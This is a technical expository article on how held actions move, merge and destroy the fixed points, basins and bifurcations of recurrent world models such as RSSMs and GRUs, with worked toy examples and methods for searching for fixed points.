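# How Actions Shape the Fixed Points of Recurrent World Models

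## Action-driven world models and what a fixed point means in them

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. A robot or a game-playing program that has one can try out actions inside the model before, or instead of, trying them in the world. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, sets three requirements. The model must keep a state that summarises more than the current observation, this state must change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and the change must reflect what the agent does. A recurrent world model meets all three with one rule that it applies again and again:

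x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)

Here x_t is the hidden (or latent) state, a list of numbers; a_t is the action at step t; and f is a neural network whose weights do not change after training.

Mathematicians have long studied rules of this form as dynamical systems with inputs. In the simplest case, the input never changes, and the state may settle at one point, repeat a cycle or wander. But an agent's actions change, and each change can make the points where the state would settle move, merge or vanish. When the actions may vary freely, such a model is hard to describe and to prove anything about.

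### The recurrent state-space model

The standard example is the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it as part of PlaNet, an agent that learns control tasks from camera images. The later Dreamer agents inherited it. An RSSM splits its state into two parts, a deterministic part h_t and a stochastic part z_t, and one step of prediction runs as follows:

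h_{t+1} = g(h_t, z_t, a_t)

z_{t+1} ~ p(z | h_{t+1})

The first line is deterministic. The function g is usually a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of its old memory to keep at each step. The second line draws z_t at random from a distribution that depends on the new h_t. The action enters only through g, so it affects z_t only through h_t. The state is x_t = (h_t, z_t).

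The PlaNet paper argues that a model with purely random transitions struggles to remember anything for more than a few steps. A purely deterministic model can represent only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. In the paper's experiments, good planning needed both random and deterministic parts.

While the agent is acting in the world, an encoder draws z_t using the current image. Training pulls the distribution p, which is computed without that image, towards the encoder's distribution, so the model can imagine future states by drawing from p. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a loop that encodes one real observation, then repeatedly picks an action, updates h and draws z from p, with no further observations. A decoder can turn each imagined state back into an image, but the loop can run without the decoder.

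*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the version most later work builds on. Its z is made of categorical variables, each taking one value from a fixed list, and the 200-million-parameter model has 8,192 recurrent units. The agent learns its behaviour from imagined sequences of about 15 steps, but the model can run for longer. Given five frames of video and the full list of actions, it predicted the next 45 frames.

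Recurrent models no longer lead the field as a whole. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the transformer, which looks back over a window of past inputs instead of carrying a running state, as a dominant paradigm. Of the 163 implementation papers that Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) classified in *From Generation to Simulation*, 63 used diffusion models, 37 used autoregressive generators, and 29 used latent-dynamics or latent-action models. Their survey concentrates on models that generate images and scenes, so it probably understates the use of recurrent models in control. But the Dreamer line has also moved to transformers. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4 on one in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* because they judged that the older architecture could not fit complex real-world data.

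In robotics, by contrast, several 2026 papers use RSSMs. *DreamLander* (2026) builds a planetary lander on DreamerV3, and *DWMP* (2026) uses a GRU-based RSSM to get a humanoid robot over obstacles. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) updates an RSSM's dynamics after deployment, and *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains an RSSM for four-legged robots of different builds. *DreamMimic* (2026) uses an RSSM only to supply predictive features, not to plan. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests DreamerV3 alongside a transformer and a structured state-space model. The structured state-space model is also a recurrence, so the analysis below applies to it directly. To apply the analysis to a transformer, one would first have to treat the whole window of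 past frames and actions as the state.

### Frozen maps, fixed points and basins

If the agent takes the same action a at every step, f becomes a map from states to states. This map, which sends x to f(x, a), is called the frozen map of the held action a. A fixed point is a state that the frozen map sends to itself, so f(x, a) = x. In a world model, it represents a prediction that nothing further will happen while the agent keeps doing the same thing, as when a game character walks into a wall and the imagined picture stops changing.

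Whether nearby states approach a fixed point or move away from it depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state. After one step, a small displacement from the fixed point becomes roughly the Jacobian times that displacement. The eigenvalues give the factors by which displacements grow or shrink along particular directions (complex eigenvalues add a rotation). The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1, and unstable if any has absolute value above 1. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, this test is inconclusive.

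An attractor is a set of states in which nearby trajectories end up. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, but cycles and chaotic sets can also be attractors, and a frozen map may have no stable fixed point. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that the frozen map carries to it.

A model with two state variables, u and v, and a single number as its action shows all of this:

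u_{t+1} = tanh(2u_t + a)

v_{t+1} = 0.5u_t + 0.5v_t

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and v is a running average of u. At a fixed point, v = u and u = tanh(2u + a). The Jacobian there has first row (2(1 − u²), 0) and second row (0.5, 0.5). Because of the zero, its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 2(1 − u²) and 0.5.

| Held action a | Fixed point (u = v) | Eigenvalues | Type |
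|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0.17, 0.5 | stable |
| 0 | 0 | 2, 0.5 | unstable |
| 0 | 0.958 | 0.17, 0.5 | stable |
| 0.3 | −0.908 | 0.35, 0.5 | stable |
| 0.3 | −0.311 | 1.81, 0.5 | unstable |
| 0.3 | 0.978 | 0.09, 0.5 | stable |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.02, 0.5 | stable |

The line u = 0 separates the two basins when a = 0, and the boundary moves to u = −0.311 when a = 0.3. The starting point u = −0.2 therefore lies in a different basin under each action, even though the weights are the same. Under a = 0, u passes through −0.38, −0.64 and −0.86 on its way to the low fixed point. Under a = 0.3, it passes through −0.10, 0.10 and 0.46 on its way to the high one. Under a = 1, only one basin remains.

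A fixed point describes a model's long-run behaviour, but imagined rollouts are short. Over 15 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.5 shrinks a displacement to about 0.003 per cent of its original size, while an eigenvalue of 0.99 leaves 86 per cent of it. With the larger eigenvalue, the fixed point's attraction will have little effect on an agent that trains on 15-step rollouts. This is one reason to also look for slow points, which are states that a frozen map changes very little, whether or not a fixed point is nearby.

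### Taking the randomness out

These definitions require a deterministic map, but an RSSM is stochastic. It samples z after every update of h, so the state keeps fluctuating even when the action is held constant. The usual remedy is to replace the sample with the mean if z is Gaussian, or with the mode (the most probable class of each variable) if z is categorical. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) did this to plot the latent states of trained RSSMs, but still sampled z in the rollouts it plotted. Computing fixed points requires making the replacement at every step of the rollout, which removes the randomness from the dynamics.

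That can discard a lot. DreamerV3 mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable so that none can become deterministic. Suppose z has 32 variables of 32 classes each, the size that *ARROW* (2026) uses in a DreamerV3-style model. Each variable then differs from its mode at least 0.97 per cent of the time, and the chance that all 32 equal their modes in one step is at most 73 per cent. Over 15 steps that chance is below 1 per cent, so a sampled rollout of that length almost never follows the mode path exactly. A difference in one variable out of 32 may do little harm, but the effect has to be measured in each model.

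Near a basin boundary, randomness could decide which fixed point the state reaches. In the two-variable example with a = 0, the deterministic map sends a state at u = 0.01 to the high fixed point, but a small random kick can send it to the low one. If the modeled future can branch, for example because an opponent may go left or right, replacing the random draw with its mode discards one branch. Using the mode also makes f jump wherever the most probable class changes. Between jumps, the Jacobian treats z as constant, so it does not show that a jump is close. Using the mean causes a different error, because for a nonlinear function the path of the mean state differs from the mean of the random paths.

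### Ways of driving the model

A world model's fixed points depend on how actions are fed into the model. Much of the theory of recurrent networks starts with the case of no input, represented by setting the input to zero, but a world model may never receive a zero input. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for testing agents, offers 18 joystick actions, and *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) notes that doing nothing ("NO-OP") is one of them. Suppose the model encodes each action as a vector with a 1 in that action's position and 0 elsewhere. NO-OP then has its own 1, so the all-zero vector matches no action. A fixed point under zero input would therefore describe the network's behavior under an input that no player can produce.

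When actions are continuous, the zero vector may be a valid action, but it does not necessarily mean rest. In the quadruped model mentioned above, an action specifies target joint positions, so the zero vector, if it is in range, commands a particular pose. For video without action labels, Dreamer 4 uses a learned embedding rather than the zero vector.

A held action avoids the problem because the analyst chooses an action that exists. Two different action labels may still have the same effect in the world. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that in the game Phoenix, down-left, left and up-left all register as left. A learned model receives a different input for each of the three, and only training makes its three frozen maps agree.

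Planners work with action sequences fixed in advance. At each step, PlaNet samples candidate sequences, runs each through the model, keeps the best, and samples again around those. It then carries out only the first action before planning again. Berger and colleagues call prediction under a fixed list of actions an open-loop rollout. In a closed-loop rollout, a policy picks each action from the current latent state, which is how Dreamer agents train in imagination. ARROW and DreamMimic, however, use "open-loop" for any prediction without observations, regardless of how the actions are chosen.

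With a deterministic policy a = π(x), the model again has no free input and maps x to f(x, π(x)). Any fixed point of this combined map is also a fixed point of the frozen map for the action chosen there. Its stability can differ between the two maps because, under the policy, displacing the state also changes the action. In the two-variable example, the policy a = −1.5u turns the first equation into u_{t+1} = tanh(0.5u_t). The origin, which is unstable when a is held at 0, is now stable and the only fixed point. The frozen maps' fixed points and their eigenvalues are therefore not enough to predict where a policy will take the model.

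### Admissible sequences and safety

An agent's actions may be limited. A motor has a maximum torque, a valve can turn only so fast, and a controller may have to hold each action for a minimum time. An action sequence is admissible if it respects all the stated limits on range, order, rate of change and hold time.

Even a small action set produces an enormous number of action sequences. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DreamerV3 uses the full Atari action sets by default, and the full set has 18 actions. That gives 18 frozen maps, few enough to study one at a time, but 18^50, or about 6 × 10^62, sequences of 50 steps. Fifty steps cover little more than three seconds of play, because DreamerV3 repeats each Atari action for four frames and the game runs at 60 frames a second. PlaNet's planner evaluates thousands of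 sequences at every step, a tiny fraction of 18^50. If the agent may change its action only at every tenth step, 18^5 of the 50-step sequences remain, about 1.9 million, and a computer could run them all from a given starting state. With continuous actions, the number of sequences is infinite.

This matters for safety because a proof about a learned model usually has to rely on a finite summary of it: a list of regions of the state space and, for each region and action, the regions that may come next. A program can search every path through the list and confirm that none reaches a forbidden region. The result applies to the model only if the summary includes every step the model can take under an admissible action. Suppose someone summarises the two-variable example from its behaviour under a = 0, as a low region and a high region with no passage between them. The proof would then rule out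 a passage that is possible, since three steps of a = 1 from the low fixed point bring u to 0.16, after which a = 0 carries the state to the high fixed point. Checking each constant action separately can also miss such passages, because an agent may switch actions long before the state settles. The unchecked sequences cannot be dismissed as unlikely, because a planner searches for the sequence that scores best in the model, and an error that inflates a sequence's score makes the planner more likely to choose it. Even if the summary holds for every admissible sequence, the proof covers only the learned model f. Kim points out that a model trained only to predict observed transitions may learn correlations without learning what other actions would have caused, so a correct proof about the model can be wrong about the world.

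## Finding fixed and slow points under one held action

Running the model under one held action until the state stops moving finds a stable fixed point. This method misses unstable fixed points because the state moves away from them. The most important unstable points are saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Basin boundaries run through saddles, as the line u = 0 does in the two-variable example. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) proposed what is now the standard method, a search that can find both stable and unstable points.

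### The standard search

The search relies on a function that measures how far the frozen map moves a state in one step:

q(x, a) = ½‖f(x, a) − x‖²

The double bars denote the length of a vector. At a fixed point of the held action a, whatever its stability, q is zero, and everywhere else it is positive. Sussillo and Barak worked with continuous-time networks, in which a velocity takes the place of f(x, a) − x, but the procedure is the same:

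1. Run the model on ordinary inputs and pick many of the states it visits as starting points.
2. From each starting point, adjust x to make q smaller, keeping the action and the weights fixed.
3. Keep the points where q falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Merge points so close together that they are probably the same one.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and read the stability from its eigenvalues.

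The search has to start from many points because q can have many separate minima. States the model has visited are sensible starting points, since the state space of a large network is too big to cover evenly and the points of most interest lie near the model's usual paths.

In one test, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which a short input pulse could set to +1 or −1. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Of the rest, 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and two had four unstable directions. To see whether the network used the saddles, they varied the strength of a pulse that normally flipped one bit. As they increased the strength from zero, the state came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other memory.

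*FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a TensorFlow toolbox that computes the derivatives automatically, so users don't have to derive them by hand for each new architecture. It handles GRUs and the related LSTM (long short-term memory) networks. On the three-bit task, it found eight stable fixed points and some saddles in an LSTM with only 16 units.

rnntoolkit, a PyTorch package with a similar search, has several settings for the user to choose. By default, it stops when q is below 10^−12 or after 5,000 iterations, merges points within 0.001 of each other, and discards points far from the starting states. It keeps points whose q is still large when the iterations run out, so the user has to filter them out. The distance filter is also risky for a world model, because if the agent rarely holds an action for long, that action's fixed points may lie far from every visited state and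 be discarded. Another package, canns, compares states and inputs together when it removes duplicates, so a state fixed under two different actions counts as two points.

### Each input has its own fixed points

Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, each set by a different constant input. This is the closest of their experiments to a world model under a held action, because the input stays on throughout. For each oscillation, they put its input value into q, started the search from states on the oscillation, and found a fixed point in the middle. None of these points existed without the input. Each had two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The four slowest oscillations also had a second fixed point, outside the loop.

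For all 51 inputs, the imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues at these central points closely matched the target frequency, even though the state circles the points at a distance and never settles at them. Along every oscillation, the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic one, so the linear approximation still held at that distance.

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) later analysed a 100-unit network trained on the same task. They identified its attractor as a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state goes round forever. When the input set a target of 1.9 Hz, their two-variable model of the network cycled at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. Minimising q finds only the unstable point inside such a loop and cannot find the loop itself, because the state on it keeps moving.

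Many studies search for fixed points at a single input, and Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, describe zero as the typical choice. They trained networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types. Searching from more than 25,000 starting states, they found five stable points and seven saddles in a 10-unit GRU, and three stable points and four saddles in a 16-unit one. Both networks had fewer stable points than request types. These counts apply only when the network is receiving no words.

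The best-known zero-input study is Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to judge whether a review was positive or negative, and found about 500 approximate fixed points for each kind, lying along a curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the curve and negative words pushed it towards the other. The state hardly moved between such words. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, while the average review was about 175 words long, so an early word could still affect the network's judgment at the end of the review.

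Zero was a good stand-in for an average word, because the average word vector lay within 0.008 of zero and linearising around that vector instead did not change the results. Zero is not a good stand-in for one emphatic word repeated indefinitely. The same reasoning does not justify using zero for joystick actions encoded as a single 1 among zeros, since each lies at distance 1 from zero and their average is not an action.

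A network's fixed points can depend strongly on its input, as they do in a 100-unit decision network that Marraffa and colleagues analysed. The network's task is to report the sign of one of two sensory signals. With both signals off, states near the origin, where trials begin, settle to a stable fixed point. With the relevant signal on, at every strength in the range they explored, there are two stable fixed points, one for each decision, and an unstable one between them. Changing the signal moves the unstable point and the basin boundary with it, so the same starting state leads to a different decision. An analysis restricted to the region near the origin at zero input would miss the dynamics that produce the decision.

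### A small q can be misleading

Minimising q sometimes ends at a state where q is small but not zero. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(f(x, a) − x), where J is the Jacobian, I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transpose. Away from a fixed point, the gradient can be zero only if J has an eigenvalue of 1. This happens, for example, just beyond a fold, the input value at which a stable and an unstable fixed point merge and disappear. Sussillo and Barak use the term "ghost" for the slow point that remains.

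At a = 0.55, the two-variable example has a ghost near u = −0.716, where a step changes u by less than 0.009. The only fixed point for this action is the high one, at u = 0.987. A state that starts at u = −0.958, the low fixed point for a = 0, reaches only −0.67 after 15 steps and passes zero at step 26. The ghost would therefore matter far more than the fixed point in a 15-step rollout.

A network can also use slow points for memory. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires remembering two numbers. The network stored them on a surface of slow points, with q below 10^−4, that contained only two fixed points. When they replaced the network with linear approximations taken at the slow points, these reproduced the effect of a new pulse with mean squared errors of 0.0067 for the newest value and 0.074 for the one before it.

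Marraffa and colleagues object that the threshold for a slow point is subjective, and that linear approximations are valid around fixed points but not around slow ones. The second objection seems too strong over short times, given those errors, but it is reasonable over long times. Other researchers had described a 256-unit network as storing an angle on a ring of slow points. Marraffa and colleagues found that the ring consists of two paths from an unstable fixed point to a stable one, so almost every state on it drifts to the stable point and the angle is eventually lost. Whether this loss matters depends on how long the model has to store the angle.

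GRUs, the usual deterministic part of an RSSM, need particular care. One update is

h_{t+1} = m ⊙ h_t + (1 − m) ⊙ c

c = tanh(U(r ⊙ h_t) + W a_t + b)

The symbol ⊙ means unit-by-unit multiplication, and c is a candidate for the new state. The update gate m and the reset gate r, both computed from h_t and a_t, each hold one number between 0 and 1 per unit. When a unit's value in m is close to 1, its update gate is nearly closed and the unit keeps almost all of its old value.

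At a fixed point, h_{t+1} and h_t are the same vector h, and the first equation becomes (1 − m) ⊙ (c − h) = 0. Since m never quite reaches 1, dividing by 1 − m leaves

h = tanh(U(r ⊙ h) + W a + b)

Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) note in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* that the update gate does not affect where the fixed points are, while the reset gate does. An action feeds into the candidate and both gates, but its effect on the update gate cannot move a fixed point. The same holds in an RSSM once the mean or mode replaces the random draw of z, because z then depends only on h.

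The update gate does affect what happens near the point. Write C for the Jacobian of the candidate and M for the diagonal matrix of the gate values. At a fixed point, the full Jacobian is

J = I + (I − M)(C − I)

As the gates close, M approaches I and all eigenvalues of J move towards 1, so displacements grow or shrink more slowly. J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 only when C does, so the update gate cannot change the action at which a fold occurs.

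*Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (Jordan, Sokół and Park, 2019) concludes that the update gate changes only the speed of the dynamics. For the paper's continuous-time version, this is true if all units share one gate value, but it can fail when the values differ. For example, two units with the candidate c = (tanh(1.5h₁ − 2h₂), tanh(h₁)) have a fixed point at the origin. If both update gates are at 0.9, the eigenvalues of J have absolute value 0.98 and the origin is stable. If only the first gate drops to 0.5, they have absolute value 1.11 and the origin is unstable. A held action could cause this change through the update gate alone, without moving the fixed point.

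A nearly closed gate also makes q small wherever the state happens to be, because for a GRU

q = ½‖(1 − m) ⊙ (c − h)‖²

Suppose m = 0.999 for every unit. A state 0.14 from its candidate then has a q just under 10^−8, which would pass the threshold that Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used. With the gate fully open, its q would be about 0.01, a million times larger. A search for true fixed points in a GRU could instead minimise ½‖c − h‖², which has exactly the same zeros and does not shrink when the gate closes. The original q is still the right measure of how slowly the model moves.

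Trained GRUs tend to have very slow directions. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) reports the largest real part among the eigenvalues at each fixed point, on a continuous-time scale where zero separates stable from unstable. In networks of 100 units, the median was −0.033 for GRUs and 2.587 for plain recurrent networks. In networks of six units, the medians were 0.005 and 2.750. This agrees with the analysis in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020), where slow directions accumulate as the update gate becomes more like an on-off switch, and in the limit some unstable points become marginally stable without fine-tuning of the weights.

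Slow directions make it hard to tell how far away a fixed point is. In a linear approximation, the distance along a direction with eigenvalue λ is the current step divided by 1 − λ. If the step is 0.0001 and λ is 0.999, the estimated distance is 0.1, a thousand times the step, and there may be no fixed point there. It can help to run the frozen map for much longer than any real rollout. Sussillo and Barak ran their averaging network for 1,000 seconds to see its slow points drift, although a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds.

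### Exact search in piecewise-linear networks

Some networks allow an exact calculation. In a piecewise-linear network, each unit's nonlinearity is a ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + W max(0, x_t) + B a_t + b

Once the signs of all the units are known, this is a linear equation. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for each of the others. Under a held action a, the only possible fixed point with those signs is

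x = (I − A − WD)^{−1}(B a + b)

provided the inverse exists. If the signs of the solution match D, the fixed point is real. If they do not, it is an artefact of having assumed the wrong signs.

Trying every sign pattern is difficult because N units have 2^N of them. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCYFI, an algorithm that avoids trying them all. It picks a random pattern and solves the equation. If the solution's signs do not match the pattern, it uses those signs as the next pattern and solves again, restarting from new random patterns along the way. It also finds cycles of k states, for which there are roughly 2^{Nk} combinations of patterns. The algorithm leaves out the input term, but under a held action B a + b is a constant. This constant depends on the action, so the search has to be repeated for every action.

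In tests on two-unit networks, the number of patterns SCYFI tried before finding a cycle grew about linearly with the cycle's length, while the number tried by an exhaustive search would grow exponentially. For larger networks, the researchers built ones with a known fixed point and counted the patterns SCYFI tried before finding it. In the cases they considered reasonable, the count grew polynomially or more slowly with the number of units.

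The proof that SCYFI's search takes at most linear time requires conditions that make ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ less than 1. Under those conditions, any two states move closer together at every step, so there is only one fixed point and simply running the model would find it. For networks with several attractors, the evidence for SCYFI's speed comes from experiments.

Each point SCYFI returns is exact up to rounding, but SCYFI may miss some. Eisenmann and colleagues show that the search almost surely succeeds with enough random starts, but the number needed isn't known in advance. Even tiny networks can have many fixed points. Jordan and colleagues observed up to 11 in a two-unit GRU. A single GRU unit can have three, so ten units that don't interact could have 3^10, or 59,049.

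Finding the cycles can be essential, because a search for fixed points alone can miss a network's main behaviour. For example, Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a rat or mouse neuron, and the neuron's regular spiking corresponded to a stable cycle of 39 states in the network.

In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026) computed basin boundaries by using SCYFI to find the saddles and then tracing, region by region, the set of states that each saddle attracts. In a 25-unit network trained on a neuron's voltage, one boundary separated a spiking cycle from a resting state. The resting state was 1.2 from the boundary and the cycle was at least 2.3 from it, so a smaller push could move the network out of rest than out of spiking. In a world model, this distance would measure how large an error in the latent state must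 be to change the predicted outcome.

The method misses a boundary if SCYFI doesn't find that boundary's saddle, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially. The maps it analyses have no input term, so a world model would need a separate set of boundaries for each held action. Neither algorithm applies directly to a GRU, which is not piecewise linear. An analyst could train a ReLU network to imitate the GRU, but the results would be exact only for the ReLU network.

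### Attractors that inputs can reach

A stable fixed point does not affect a model whose state never enters its basin. In *Warming Up Recurrent Neural Networks to Maximise Reachable Multistability Greatly Improves Learning*, Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) therefore count only reachable attractors. An attractor of a held input is reachable if some given input sequence takes the initial state into its basin. In the two-variable example, suppose the state starts at the low fixed point for a = 0 and the agent may use only a = 0 and a = 0.3. The state then never rises above −0.908, so the high attractor is unreachable, although it exists under both actions. Also allowing a = 1 makes it reachable.

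To measure this, Lambrechts and colleagues take states from random moments in a batch of input sequences. They hold one random input fixed, run the network for a long time (2,000 steps in several experiments), and count final states within 0.0001 of each other as one attractor. The score is the number of distinct attractors divided by the number of starting states. This method can overcount attractors, because a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9999 keeps 82 per cent of a displacement after 2,000 steps, so two states slowly approaching the same attractor can be counted as two. Two states at different points on the same cycle would also be counted as two.

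Even so, the score tracked learning closely. On a task that required remembering five numbers from a noisy sequence, GRUs began to improve only when their score began to rise. This alone could mean that learning creates attractors, rather than attractors helping learning. So Lambrechts and colleagues also raised the score before training by adjusting the initial weights, a procedure they call warmup.

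They tested it on a task where the network had to repeat the first number of a sequence after 50, 300 or 600 steps. Always answering zero would give an expected error of 1. After 50 rounds of training, conventionally initialised networks had average errors above 0.5, while all the warmed-up ones were below 0.001. In a maze where the agent had to remember a cue along a corridor of length 200, warmed-up networks learned the best policy before the conventional ones, except for one LSTM variant.

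Warmup did not help on a task that showed the network a scrambled image of a digit one pixel at a time, and LSTMs and GRUs did worse with it. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to a loss of precision, since a network that stores everything in a limited set of attractors cannot represent fine differences. Warming up only half of each layer restored the precision and kept most of the benefit. The averages come from three random seeds, but chance is unlikely to explain the large gap on the memory task. Reachable attractors seem to help when a network has to remember something for a long time, but seem to matter much less when it has to combine many small pieces of evidence.

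The score depends on which sequences the researcher runs first and which inputs they then hold constant. It will not reflect attractors that only unusual sequences can reach, or those that exist only for a narrow range of actions. When actions are continuous, an analyst cannot search under every one. Testing ten values for each of six action components already takes a million searches, and a fixed point could still appear and vanish between two neighbouring values.

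## How fixed points move, merge and vanish as a held action is varied

Searching for fixed points at separate action values leaves the values in between unexamined. A small change in the held action usually moves each fixed point slightly without changing its stability, so an analyst can follow a fixed point from one action to the next instead of searching again. The exceptions are bifurcations, the action values at which a fixed point appears, vanishes or changes stability.

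### How fast a fixed point moves

Write x* for a fixed point under the held action a, so that f(x*, a) = x*. If a changes slightly and x* remains a fixed point, both sides of this equation must change by the same amount. Differentiating with respect to a gives

J dx*/da + ∂f/∂a = dx*/da

where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point and ∂f/∂a is the action's effect on the next state when the current state stays the same. Solving for the movement of the fixed point gives

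dx*/da = (I − J)^{−1} ∂f/∂a

By the implicit function theorem, if f is smooth and I − J has an inverse, each action near a has exactly one fixed point near x*, and that point moves at this rate as the action varies.

For a stable fixed point, the inverse equals the sum I + J + J² + ..., so it adds up the action's effect over all later steps. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, it multiplies the one-step effect by 1/(1 − λ). That factor is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 100 when λ is 0.99. When λ is 1, the inverse does not exist, and the theorem no longer guarantees a nearby fixed point to follow.

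In a GRU, the update gate drops out of the formula because I − J and ∂f/∂a both contain the factor I − M, which cancels. This leaves (I − C)^{−1} ∂c/∂a, where c is the candidate and C is its Jacobian. A nearly closed gate therefore does not make the fixed point move more slowly as the action changes.

### Fold, period doubling and Neimark–Sacker

The eigenvalues of J change continuously with the action. A stable fixed point loses its stability when an eigenvalue, or a complex pair, reaches absolute value 1. If only one number in the action varies, this normally happens in one of three ways.

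| Bifurcation | Eigenvalue | What happens to the fixed point | What the state does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | merges with an unstable one and vanishes | leaves for another attractor |
| Period doubling | −1 | survives but becomes unstable | alternates between two values |
| Neimark–Sacker | complex pair of absolute value 1 | survives but becomes unstable | circles the point on a closed curve |

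The last column describes the gentle form of the period-doubling and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations, in which a small stable oscillation grows out of the fixed point. Both also have an abrupt form, in which an unstable oscillation shrinks onto the fixed point and the state then moves somewhere further away.

Of the three bifurcations, only the fold can create new fixed points (Ceni, 2021, *Interpreting multi-stable behaviour in input-driven recurrent neural networks*). At the other two, no eigenvalue equals 1, so I − J stays invertible and the fixed point moves smoothly through the bifurcation. An analyst therefore has to track the eigenvalues as well as the fixed point's position to detect these two.

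A single neuron with a negative self-connection, x_{t+1} = tanh(−2x_t + a), shows period doubling. At a = 0 the origin has eigenvalue −2, and the state alternates between 0.958 and −0.958. As |a| grows, the two values move closer together, and at |a| = 2.296 they merge into a stable fixed point at distance 0.707 from zero. Ceni's thesis gives a different formula for this boundary, a mirror image of the fold curve, which would put it at |a| = 0.533. This appears to be a mistake, because at a = 1, which is past 0.533, the fixed point is at 0.329 and is still unstable, with eigenvalue −1.78.

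Neimark–Sacker bifurcations need at least two state variables. *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs* (Haschke and Steil, 2004) uses a pair of neurons with the update x_{t+1} = tanh(Wx_t + a), where W has rows (0.7, −1.1) and (1.1, 0.7) and each neuron receives its own input. Without input, the eigenvalues at the origin are 0.7 ± 1.1i, with absolute value 1.30, and the state circles the origin. A strong input pushes the neurons towards the flat ends of tanh, which shrinks the eigenvalues. The oscillation stops once the input vector's length reaches roughly 0.8, whatever its direction.

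Changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the input. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) tracked the fixed points for each input symbol during training. Every network began with one stable fixed point per symbol and learned the time-dependent behaviour slowly while these points stayed stable. When the largest eigenvalue passed 1 in absolute value, the networks began to oscillate under a constant input. The paper adds that instability alone does not prove a periodic orbit exists, so it is still worth running the model to see where the state goes.

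### One neuron in full

The first equation of the two-variable example, with x in place of u, is

x_{t+1} = tanh(2x_t + a)

No formula gives its fixed points for a chosen a, but the reverse is easy. A state x is a fixed point exactly when

a = atanh(x) − 2x

where atanh is the inverse of tanh. Plotted with a on the horizontal axis, this is an S-shaped curve. At a = 0 it passes through the three fixed points already listed for that action, at −0.958, 0 and 0.958. The eigenvalue at x is again 2(1 − x²).

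For this map, the general formula for the movement of a fixed point becomes

dx*/da = (1 − x²)/(2x² − 1)

As a increases, the fixed point on the low branch rises at a rate of 0.10 per unit of a at a = 0, 0.27 at a = 0.3, 1.25 at a = 0.5 and 5.2 at a = 0.53. The unstable point moves down to meet it. The two merge at x = −0.707, where x² = ½ and the eigenvalue reaches 1. Substituting this x into the equation for a gives a = 0.533. By symmetry, the high fixed point merges with the unstable one at x = 0.707 and a = −0.533.

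The low state becomes easier to dislodge before it vanishes. At a = 0.523, 0.01 short of the fold, the stable point is at −0.763 and the unstable one at −0.644, so an error of 0.12 in the state is enough to carry it into the other basin. At a = 0, it takes an error of 0.96.

Suppose an agent raises a from −0.6 to 0.6 in small steps and then lowers it again, holding each value until the state settles.

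| Held action a | State on the way up | State on the way down |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.989 | −0.989 |
| −0.5 | −0.986 | 0.802 |
| 0 | −0.958 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | 0.986 |
| 0.6 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Between the two folds, the neuron's state depends on both the action's current value and which end of its range the action last reached. Because of this hysteresis, returning the action to its old value does not undo the jump.

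The strength of the self-connection sets the width of this range. Ceni gives the fold curve for a general weight m greater than 1. With s = √(1 − 1/m), the folds lie at

|a| = ms − atanh(s)

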